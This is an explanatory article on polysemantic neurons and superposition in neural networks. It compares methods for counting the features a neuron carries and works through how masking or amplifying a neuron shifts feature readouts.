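# Neuron polysemanticity and sensitivity to perturbation in neural networks

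## Neurons, features and the kinds of perturbation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation vector, and each entry in it is a neuron. Training sets the weights, and no engineer decides in advance what a given neuron should detect. Some neurons end up responding to one recognisable property of the input and are called monosemantic, while polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated properties.

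Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to interpret, and they may also make it fragile. If one neuron helps to encode a dozen unrelated properties, disturbing that neuron could corrupt all of them. Two claims about this fragility are often conflated. The first is that a neuron that encodes many properties is more sensitive, meaning that a change of a given type and size to the neuron alters the network's output more. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this claim directly in *Signal in the Noise*, though only in two small language models. The second is that a layer that packs in many properties is more vulnerable to small changes, including changes to the input. Neither claim implies the other, because they depend on different facts about how a network represents what it has learned.

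### Neurons with several meanings

InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a well-documented polysemantic neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers checked whether these images share some subtle shape by using feature visualisation, a technique that generates images to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The generated images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element that would explain all three.

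A neuron is polysemantic only if the features it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, but these features are related, so the neuron doesn't qualify. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many different types of feature, and reserves the term polysemantic for neurons whose features are unrelated. Researchers have to judge which features are unrelated, and they can be wrong. A neuron that tracks a single concept will look polysemantic to a researcher who doesn't recognize the concept. Researchers can also see a single concept where there is none. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, earlier work found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction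 show a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a car" or "is in French". The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum

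h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The component of wᵢ on a particular neuron is the feature's loading on that neuron. A neuron is monosemantic when one feature loads on it and polysemantic when two or more unrelated features do. Later layers can read a feature back by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction.

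Treating each feature as one direction is a simplification, because some concepts in language models span several dimensions or lie along curves, as Shi and colleagues note. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and settled loosely on a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network.

Whether individual neurons deserve attention depends on the layer. In some layers, one could rotate all the activation vectors and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior, so the axes have no special significance. An activation function like the ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language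 models, these are the hidden units of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every position in the text separately). Other researchers use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector.

Researchers know the feature directions in a toy network but have to estimate them in a trained one. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Gong and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 learned directions. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations accurately and for using few directions at a time, in the hope that each direction will match one feature. This works only partly. An SAE can split one feature into several, and Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones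 on several standard evaluations. These errors affect any count of the features in a neuron, as does the choice of how large a loading must be to count.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on how the feature directions line up with the neuron axes. In a layer with two neurons and two features, if the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature and both are monosemantic. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons polysemantic. The rotation preserves the information in the layer and keeps the directions perpendicular, so projecting onto one direction still picks up nothing of the other.

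Superposition is a different condition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readout of another changes too. For example, suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the other two read −0.5. A ReLU sets those false readings to zero, so recovery is perfect. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input.

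Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. InceptionV1 may contain a natural example. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in it that detects cars and, in the next layer, found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This arrangement works as long as cars and dogs seldom occupy the same part of an image.

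When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must carry more than one feature, so superposition guarantees some polysemanticity. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as the rotated pair shows, because rotation changes which features load on which neurons but not the angles between feature directions. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore does not prove superposition. That requires knowing the feature directions and using a measure such as features per dimension, the number of represented features divided by the number of available dimensions.

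### Why neurons become polysemantic

One account starts from scarcity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to every other has a capacity of 1, which amounts to a whole dimension of its own. Overlap increases the denominator and lowers the capacity. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training has a fixed budget to divide. At the best division, a little extra capacity would reduce the network's error by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. The most important features reach a full dimension while extra capacity would still be worth more than that, and the least important get nothing.

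Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a toy network with fewer neurons than features. The result depends on the kurtosis k of the inputs, which is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher for a feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong. If k is 3 or less, every feature gets a full dimension or none. If k is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is the value of extra capacity, which is the same for all features that share. With k = 11, the sharing range runs from 0.2λ to λ, and a feature with importance 0.6λ gets half a dimension. Sparse features therefore produce more polysemantic neurons, which agrees with the five-feature experiment. The model assumes independent features and leaves out rotation as a cause of polysemanticity.

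Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report by Lecomte and colleagues (2023), attributes this to chance. Because a network starts with random weights, some neuron happens to correlate best with a given feature before training, and training strengthens that connection. If there is also pressure to keep few neurons active, that neuron ends up as the only one representing the feature. But the same neuron may have correlated best with two features at the start, in which case it ends up representing both. With m neurons, the probability of this for any given pair of features is 1/m.

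If the two features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and at least one stops using the neuron. If they push it in opposite directions, one can use positive activations and the other negative ones. A ReLU at the output can then distinguish them, so training leaves both on the neuron. About half of all collisions are harmless in this way, which gives roughly n²/4m shared neurons for n features and m neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results followed the formula. It predicts about 64 shared neurons in the smallest network and about four in the largest, which has sixteen neurons for every feature.

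The experiment made it easy for features to share a neuron. Each training input contained exactly one feature, so two features on the same neuron could never interfere, and an explicit penalty that developers do not commonly use pushed the network towards few active neurons. One commenter on the report predicted that sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely do. The group's later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in the neurons can also lead to sharing.

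Noise may also matter because it can favour redundant codes, which distribute one feature across several neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, notes that this encourages polysemanticity. All these mechanisms could operate in the same network, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

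### Four kinds of perturbation

The term "sensitivity" is only useful if the perturbation is specified. The most direct test is to change one neuron's activation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average value, and amplification multiplies it by a factor above one. The size of either change depends on the neuron's current activation, so setting a neuron to zero has no effect if it was already at zero. This can make comparisons between neurons misleading, because a neuron with many features will probably be active on more inputs, and ablating it may do more damage on average for that reason alone.

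A researcher can instead push the whole activation vector along some direction, such as a feature's direction, which changes many neurons at once. Pushing by an amount a along wᵢ changes the readout of feature j by a(wᵢ · wⱼ). For a given a, this change depends only on the angle between the two directions, not on the neuron axes. In the rotated pair, a push along one feature doesn't change the readout of the other, even though both neurons are polysemantic. In a layer with superposition, some pushes along one feature must also change the readouts of others. Evidence about directions is therefore relevant to the claim about crowded layers, but it helps little in judging whether a neuron with many features is a weak point.

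A perturbation can also be permanent, as in pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, usually to make it smaller. Cutting all the outgoing weights of a neuron is the same as setting it to zero on every input, while cutting a single weight breaks one connection. Even one connection may link several pairs of features. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible links between features. But removing a neuron may also do no harm, because networks contain many unnecessary ones. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, describes prunable neurons, which one can simply ablate, and redundant neurons, which one can eliminate by rearranging the weights.

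Finally, one can change the input instead of the network. The effect on a given neuron then depends on all the layers before it. Adversarial examples are the extreme case, in which small, deliberate changes to the input cause the network to err. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence in toy networks of a link between adversarial examples and superposition.

### Two opposing expectations

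A neuron that helps represent many features seems a natural weak point, because disturbing it damages all of them. Gong and colleagues describe heavily shared neurons as hubs that concentrate the risk of interference in a small part of the network.

An older line of thought, found in *Modeling the Mind* (2015), leads to the opposite conclusion. This review of brain-inspired computing argues that a system is most robust when it distributes information equally among its units, because losing units then degrades the stored information steadily. In a network that distributes its features this way, each neuron inevitably carries many features, and each feature is also carried by many other neurons that can help preserve it if one is lost.

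The rotated pair from earlier shows both effects. Suppose the first feature is active at strength 1 and the second is absent, so that the activation vector is (0.71, 0.71). Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 0.71), and the measured strength of both features is then 0.5. In the unrotated layer, removing the first neuron erases the first feature, while removing the second does no harm. The total squared error in the rotated layer is 0.5 whichever neuron is removed. In the unrotated layer it is 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which also averages 0.5. By this measure, polysemanticity changes how the error is distributed but not its average size.

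Real networks are not linear, and their thresholds can make spreading features across neurons either harmful or protective. If a later neuron fires only when the first feature reads above 0.6, the rotated layer fails after losing either neuron, while the unrotated one fails only after losing the first. But if the layer spreads each feature evenly over ten neurons, removing one lowers the reading only to 0.9 and creates false readings of at most 0.1, which are too small to cross the same threshold. The neurons that Lecomte and colleagues studied lack this protection. Each carries two features that load on no other neuron, so ablating it destroys both.

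The number of features on a neuron therefore isn't enough to determine the effect of perturbing it without the size of their loadings. In a toy network by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), which Shi and colleagues describe, each feature uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron takes part in ten to twelve features. Removing one neuron damages at least ten features, but each of them keeps at least four of its neurons.

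## How the features in a neuron are counted

Testing whether neurons with more features are more sensitive requires a feature count for each neuron. Researchers can collect the images or passages that activate a neuron most strongly and check whether they fall into separate groups. They can also count how many of the feature directions learned by an SAE load on the neuron. The first method usually gives a degree of polysemanticity, while the second gives a whole number, and the two may rank neurons differently.

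### Clustering the inputs that activate a neuron

SemanticLens is a set of tools for inspecting image models, and one of them scores how polysemantic a neuron is. To compute the score, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate the neuron most strongly and crop each one to the part that matters for the activation. A second model, such as CLIP, then converts each crop into a vector. CLIP learned from paired images and text to place similar meanings close together, so the vectors of two cat photographs will point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm splits the vectors into two groups, and the score is

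1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the sums of the vectors in each group. The score is 0 if the two sums point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. A neuron that responds to cats and cars should get a high score, because one group will contain the cats and the other the cars.

The score always uses two groups, so it doesn't show whether a neuron has two meanings or six. A neuron with six might even score lower, because each group would mix several meanings and the two sums could be similar. Dreyer and colleagues also tried scoring how much more coherent the examples become after the split, but this agreed less well with human judgments in their user study. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, uses a version of the two-group score alongside a "clarity" score, the average similarity among a neuron's 30 top examples. Its method ranked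 first on clarity but second on polysemanticity, so two scores computed from the same vectors can rank methods differently.

Another difficulty is that CLIP's measure of similarity may not match that of the network under study. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish, which are close in meaning but may be very different features for a network that has to tell the animals apart.

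*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) avoids the second model. A hidden unit in an MLP block multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. Foote keeps the list of products before they are added and calls it a neuron embedding. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 1) has the same activation for the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), because both give a total of 2. The embeddings, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are perpendicular because a different part of the input activated the neuron each time.

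Foote's algorithm merges similar embeddings into clusters until the remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart, where distance is one minus cosine similarity, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be chosen in advance. He applied the method to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, using 10,000 passages of web text. For each neuron he kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its highest known activation. Multiplying the raw input vectors by the neuron's weights before clustering made the clusters tighter and further apart. The typical distance within a cluster fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

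Tidier clusters can still represent related features. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, but two of them concerned numbers of events, so six overstates its number of unrelated features. A researcher can also undercount features. In another neuron, examples of the main behavior outnumbered examples of a rarer one by almost 50 to 1, and a researcher who read only the first dozen examples would probably have called the neuron monosemantic.

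### The Polysemanticity Index

A clustering algorithm that has to produce two groups will divide any set of vectors, including random ones. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, therefore compare each neuron's clusters with what chance would produce. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, and treated each of its channels as a neuron. (A channel applies the same detector at every position in the image.) For each channel they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them to vectors with CLIP, and divided the vectors into between two and five clusters. They then computed three quantities:

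- Separation, S, measures how distinct the clusters are. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is 0.6 if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. S is the average silhouette for whichever number of clusters gives the highest value.
- Label alignment, Q, measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images the patches came from. It is 0 if clusters and labels are independent and 1 if they correspond perfectly.
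- Distinctness, D, measures how clearly each cluster has a name. Gupta and Kumar compared the average vector of each cluster with 1,602 text prompts, took the gap between the best match and the second best, and averaged the gaps.

The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) is the product of three calibrated scores, one for each quantity. Each score is based on how many standard deviations the quantity's real value lies above its average on 20 randomized versions of the data. This number is mapped to a range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. A neuron at chance level on all three scores has a PSI of 0.5³, or 0.125, and a neuron must score high on all three to approach 1.

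PSI separated real channels from randomized data almost perfectly. If one picks a real channel and a randomized one, the real channel has the higher score 98.7% of the time in the network's last stage and 94.0% of the time in the stage before. (The text of the paper also prints 0.599 for the last stage, but this seems to be a misprint, since the introduction gives about 0.99.)

Gupta and Kumar say that they randomized the data for S by rotating all of a channel's vectors together. A rotation preserves every distance, so it also preserves the silhouettes, and the calibrated S should be about 0.5 for every channel. Yet they report that S alone perfectly separated real from randomized channels in the last stage. The calculation apparently differed from the description, which makes it hard to know what this separation means. D is higher when clusters match one prompt much better than any other,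 but its formula does not compare the clusters with each other. A channel with one cluster of poodles and another of terriers could therefore get a high D even though its features are related.

Channels in the last stage had much higher scores than those in the previous stage, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. Another explanation is that the later channels are easier to name. High-scoring channels in the earlier stage tended to detect textures such as fur and stripes, while those in the last stage detected dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Because Q uses object classes and D uses prompts built largely from class names, both give higher scores to channels that detect objects, regardless of how many features each channel has.

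To check that the clusters mattered to the network, Gupta and Kumar chose ten high-scoring channels and replaced the patch that activated each most strongly. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the channel's usual range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it. Pasting the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. Gupta and Kumar take this as causal confirmation of the clusters, but the drop for the other cluster is puzzling. Both clusters consist of the channel's top activating patches, so a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to either. The surrounding image may also affect the response.

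The rankings are also sensitive to the settings. Scores from 50 patches had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with scores from 40 patches, and 0.21 with scores from ten. Distinctness scores from a different text encoder correlated at 0.21 with the originals. A study that used PSI to find fragile neurons could therefore select quite different neurons after a minor change in method.

### Describing each cluster in words

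*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, adds written descriptions to the clustering approach and applies it to language models. For each neuron, PRISM selects 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1% of activations. This gives a wider range than the 1,000 strongest, which might all be alike. A sentence encoder turns the excerpts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm divides them into five groups. A language model then reads 20 excerpts from each group and writes a short label. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five labels, so a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron.

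Seven people labelled the clusters for eight examples and rated how coherent the labels were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores. For one MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. Eight examples are too few to estimate how often the method fails.

Kopf and colleagues also tested the labels on new text. They had a language model write passages to fit each label, then checked whether these activated the neuron more than random passages did. For GPT-2 XL, passages written for the best of a neuron's five labels did so 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the average label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figures were 71% and 52%, where chance is 50%. Many of the labels for Llama neurons are therefore poor descriptions of what activates them. The polysemanticity score gives all five labels equal weight, so labels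 that are wrong in different ways will look dissimilar and make the neuron seem more polysemantic than it is.

PRISM uses a fixed number of clusters, so, like the SemanticLens measure, it can't count a neuron's features. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that five clusters may miss some of a neuron's concepts. They found no consistent change in polysemanticity with depth in the language models they examined, unlike in ResNet-50. The difference could come from the networks or from the scores.

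### Counting loadings above a threshold

If an SAE has already estimated the feature directions in a layer, a researcher can count features directly. The input is the list of every feature's loading on the neuron, the computation is a comparison with a threshold, and the output is a whole number. Gong and colleagues count loadings above 0.2. Consider a made-up neuron with the following loadings on eight features:

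| Feature | Loading | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.41 | Dogs |
| Puppies | 0.36 | Dogs |
| Canines | 0.24 | Dogs |
| Contracts | 0.31 | Contracts |
| Legal agreements | 0.22 | Contracts |
| French text | 0.17 | French text |
| Musical keys | 0.13 | Musical keys |
| Rainfall | 0.06 | Rainfall |

The neuron has five features at a threshold of 0.2 and seven at 0.1. But "dogs", "puppies" and "canines" are nearly the same feature, as are "contracts" and "legal agreements". Merging the features within each group reduces the counts to two and four.

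The threshold for counting a feature can change which neuron looks more polysemantic. Suppose that, after related features are merged, one neuron has four features with loadings above 0.1, two of which are above 0.2. A second neuron has a loading of 0.15 on each of six unrelated features. The first neuron has more features at a threshold of 0.2 (two against none), but the second has more at 0.1 (six against four). A study of whether polysemantic neurons are more sensitive to perturbation would therefore rank these two neurons differently depending on the threshold.

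The count also depends on the width of the layer. In a layer with d neurons, a random direction of length 1 has a typical loading of 1/√d on any one neuron, or about 0.04 when d is 512. An SAE with 32,768 such directions would give each neuron nearly 800 loadings larger than 0.1 in size, but on average fewer than one larger than 0.2. Learned directions aren't random, but the calculation shows that a count with a low threshold could include many loadings no larger than chance would produce. The same threshold is stricter in a wider layer, where typical loadings are smaller, so counts from layers of different widths are hard to compare.

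### Measuring a whole layer

Layer-level measures estimate how many features a layer represents relative to its size, without assigning the features to particular neurons. In a toy network, this is straightforward. The weight matrix W has one column for each feature, and the column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of represented features. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, and dividing it by the number of hidden dimensions m gives

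features per dimension = ‖W‖² / m

Five features of length 1 arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions have 2.5 features per dimension. Any value above 1 indicates superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) print this formula with n, which they define as the number of features, in the denominator. Their toy networks have 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. A network that represented 40 of the features at length 1 would have two features per dimension, but the printed formula would give 0.4. They also say that values above 1 imply superposition, which only makes sense if the denominator is the number of hidden dimensions.

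The measure stays the same after a rotation, so it can't be used to tell which neurons are polysemantic. It also depends on the scale of the weights, so doubling every weight quadruples the result without adding a feature. Computing it requires the true feature directions, which limits it to toy networks.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that needs only an SAE. They run many inputs through the network, add up how strongly each SAE feature activates, and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share pᵢ of the layer's activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

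F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Rare and weak features add less to F, and there is no threshold to choose. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition, ψ.

Counting effective features changes what superposition means. Bereska and colleagues note that a network might use 1,000 interpretable features but have only 50 effective ones, because most features rarely activate. If the layer had 100 neurons, ψ, the number of effective features per neuron, would be 0.5, which they would count as no superposition. Yet the layer would represent ten times as many features as it has dimensions, which is superposition in the usual sense.

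To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, with varying levels of sparsity. They first measured superposition from the networks' weights, then trained SAEs on the activations and calculated ψ from the SAEs alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. The Frobenius norm failed the same test. When calculated from the SAEs' weights, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4. The correlation shows that ψ can track differences between toy networks, but it doesn't show that ψ gives the right number of features in a language model.

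Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using existing SAEs with 32,768 features per layer. The MLP blocks had the most effective features and the attention blocks the fewest. The count peaked in the block labeled MLP 1, but the paper gives two values for it. A figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons, while the text gives 5,600, out of about 21,000 SAE features that activate. "Neurons" here means the 512 outputs of the MLP block that the SAE takes as input, not the block's hidden units, so the two values are about 20 and 11 effective features per neuron. The text repeats the factor of 20, which favors the higher value, but Bereska and colleagues don't explain the lower one.

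The number of effective features can fall while neurons become more polysemantic. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, is one of the kinds of noise that favor redundant, polysemantic codes. But when Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, the number of effective features fell by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies took up space other features could have used. This explanation remains a hypothesis because they did not count the features on each neuron, but a layer-level measure can't replace a neuron-level count. They also used effective features to study adversarial training, with mixed results.

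### Why counts are unstable

Any count based on an SAE depends on the SAE's size. A larger SAE can split a feature for dogs into features for separate breeds, which raises the count without any change in the network. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, using SAEs from half to 16 times that size. With a weak penalty on activity, the number of effective features kept rising as the SAE grew. With a strong enough penalty it levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. The researchers therefore recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings and not treating F as a literal number of features.

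Splitting is also uneven. One neuron's features may be split into individual dog breeds and another's into broad categories such as cats and cars. Gong and colleagues therefore group features with similar descriptions, using four similarity cutoffs. Grouping makes the counts more comparable, but it adds another setting that can change them.

The SAE's random initialization also affects which features it finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on the same data from the same layer of Llama 3 8B, differing only in random seed. Just 30% of the roughly 131,000 features appeared in both runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing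 in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

The features that failed to reappear were usually minor. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their rarity. The effective features measure would give them little weight, but a count of loadings counts each one the same as any other feature.

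Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same regions of activation space. The SAEs seemed to use different axes for the same region, and the number of features counted per neuron depends on those axes. If one run learns two directions, each aligned with a different neuron, and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron's count goes from one to two. A high rate of reappearance doesn't guarantee stable counts, because the study's matching rule, a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, would still treat both original features as having reappeared when each is 45 degrees from a direction in the second run.

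Methods that cluster inputs avoid these problems with SAEs but have others. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares image classifiers that base their decisions on a layer of units meant to represent concepts. An existing entropy-based score rated the units as highly polysemantic for every method and dataset, but participants in user studies found them largely monosemantic. The benchmark replaces that score with one based on visual similarity, which agrees better with the user studies, and reports results at several silhouette thresholds.

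Language models complicate the count further, because a neuron may respond to a word regardless of its meaning. For example, a neuron that only detects the word "bank" would fire in passages about both money and rivers, and so look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) found that, in a dataset built around ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form. However, the paper's correction reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2.

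## What changing one neuron does to the output

Changing a neuron's activation by an amount d alters one coordinate of the activation vector and leaves the others alone. Reading a feature means projecting the vector onto the feature's direction, so each readout changes by a simple product:

change in readout = d × loading

Masking a neuron with activation a changes its activation by d = −a, and multiplying the activation by s changes it by d = (s − 1)a. Doubling the activation shifts every readout as far as masking does, but in the opposite direction, and multiplying it by five shifts every readout four times as far. This rule and the worked examples below are original derivations from the definitions of loading and readout, not published results. The rule is exact for the readouts but only a first-order approximation for the network's output, because later layers aren't linear.

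### One feature or four

Suppose one neuron carries a single feature with loading 1, and another carries four features with loading 0.5 each. Both have an activation of 2. Masking the first neuron shifts one readout by 2, while masking the second shifts four readouts by 1 each. Which neuron is more sensitive depends on how one combines the shifts. In the table, d is the size of the change in activation.

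| Measure | One feature, loading 1 | Four features, loading 0.5 | k features, loading 1/√k | k features, loading ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | 2 | 1 | d/√k | dℓ |
| Sum of squared shifts | 4 | 4 | d² | kd²ℓ² |
| Sum of absolute shifts | 2 | 4 | d√k | kdℓ |

If a neuron represents k features and its loadings shrink as 1/√k, adding features lowers the largest shift, doesn't change the sum of squared shifts, and raises the sum of absolute shifts. If the loadings stay the same size, the largest shift doesn't change and both sums grow in proportion to k.

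If a layer has as many perpendicular features as neurons, and each feature direction has length 1, the squared loadings on each neuron add up to exactly 1, so loadings have to shrink as more features share a neuron. Superposition removes this limit. With n features and m neurons, the sum of squared loadings on a neuron averages n/m, the number of features per dimension. In the pentagon arrangement of five features in two dimensions, the sum is 2.5 for each neuron, so changing a neuron by a given amount causes 2.5 times the total squared shift in feature readouts that it would with perpendicular features. Some of that shift will be in the readouts of absent features, where a ReLU may remove it.

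The best measure also depends on how later layers use the shifts. If a later neuron responds only above a threshold, the largest shift matters most. If many small shifts push the output the same way, the sum of absolute shifts is a better measure. If the shifts push in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the sum of squares is more relevant.

The feature count is absent from the exact formula for what a neuron passes on. In a transformer, each MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that every later layer reads. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write the effect of replacing a final-layer neuron's activation n with its mean n̄ as

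x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

where x is the residual stream and w is the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron with large outgoing weights moves the residual stream further, whether it carries one feature or fifty. A test of whether feature count matters in itself would therefore have to compare neurons with similar activations and similar outgoing weights.

The features on a neuron shift together, as the first-order rule implies. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the weights of single MLP neurons into components that each correspond to a recognisable set of words. Different inputs activate a neuron through different components of its incoming weights, but when the neuron is active, all the components of its outgoing weights contribute to the output together.

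### Rotating two features

The pair of features rotated by 45 degrees shows how poorly feature count can predict sensitivity. The rotation raises each neuron's count from one to two. As in the earlier example, when only the first feature is active, at strength 1, masking the first neuron halves that feature's readout and creates a false reading of 0.5 for the other.

Doubling the same neuron gives readouts of 1.5 and −0.5. A ReLU would remove the false reading of −0.5 but not the one of 0.5 that masking causes, so even here the two changes stop being mirror images at the first nonlinearity. (Trained language models also respond differently to masking and amplification.)

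The effect of masking a neuron also depends on which features are present. If both features are active at strength 1, their contributions to the first neuron cancel, so its activation is 0, while the second neuron's is 1.41. Masking the first neuron then does nothing, and masking the second erases both features. The effect changes even though each neuron's feature count remains two.

Sensitivity to inputs need not change at all. If R is the rotation and W the next set of weights, replacing W with WRᵀ gives

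(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

for every activation vector h. For example, a later neuron that read the first feature with weights (1, 0) would now use (0.71, 0.71), and would still receive 0.71² + 0.71² = 1. A small input change that fools the network before the rotation therefore fools it afterwards too. The feature count has doubled with no effect on this kind of sensitivity, which depends instead on how feature directions overlap. The argument doesn't cover the hidden units of an MLP block, which have a privileged basis.

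### Activation size and frequency

In the first example, both neurons had an activation of 2, but a feature with strength 2 produces that activation only on a neuron where its loading is 1. Where its loading is 0.5, it produces an activation of 1. Suppose that each feature appears at strength 2 in 1% of inputs, and never with another feature on the same neuron. Masking the one-feature neuron then causes a total squared shift of 4 on 1% of inputs, or 0.04 on average. Masking the four-feature neuron shifts four readouts by 0.5 each, for a total squared shift of 1 on 4% of inputs, which also averages 0.04.

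If the four-feature neuron instead reached an activation of 2 whenever one of its features appeared, the average would be 0.16. Averaged over ordinary text, this neuron would appear four times as sensitive, even though the total squared shift on each affected input is the same for both neurons. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing neurons only on inputs where they are active and recording the size of each activation change.

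### What to put in place of the activation

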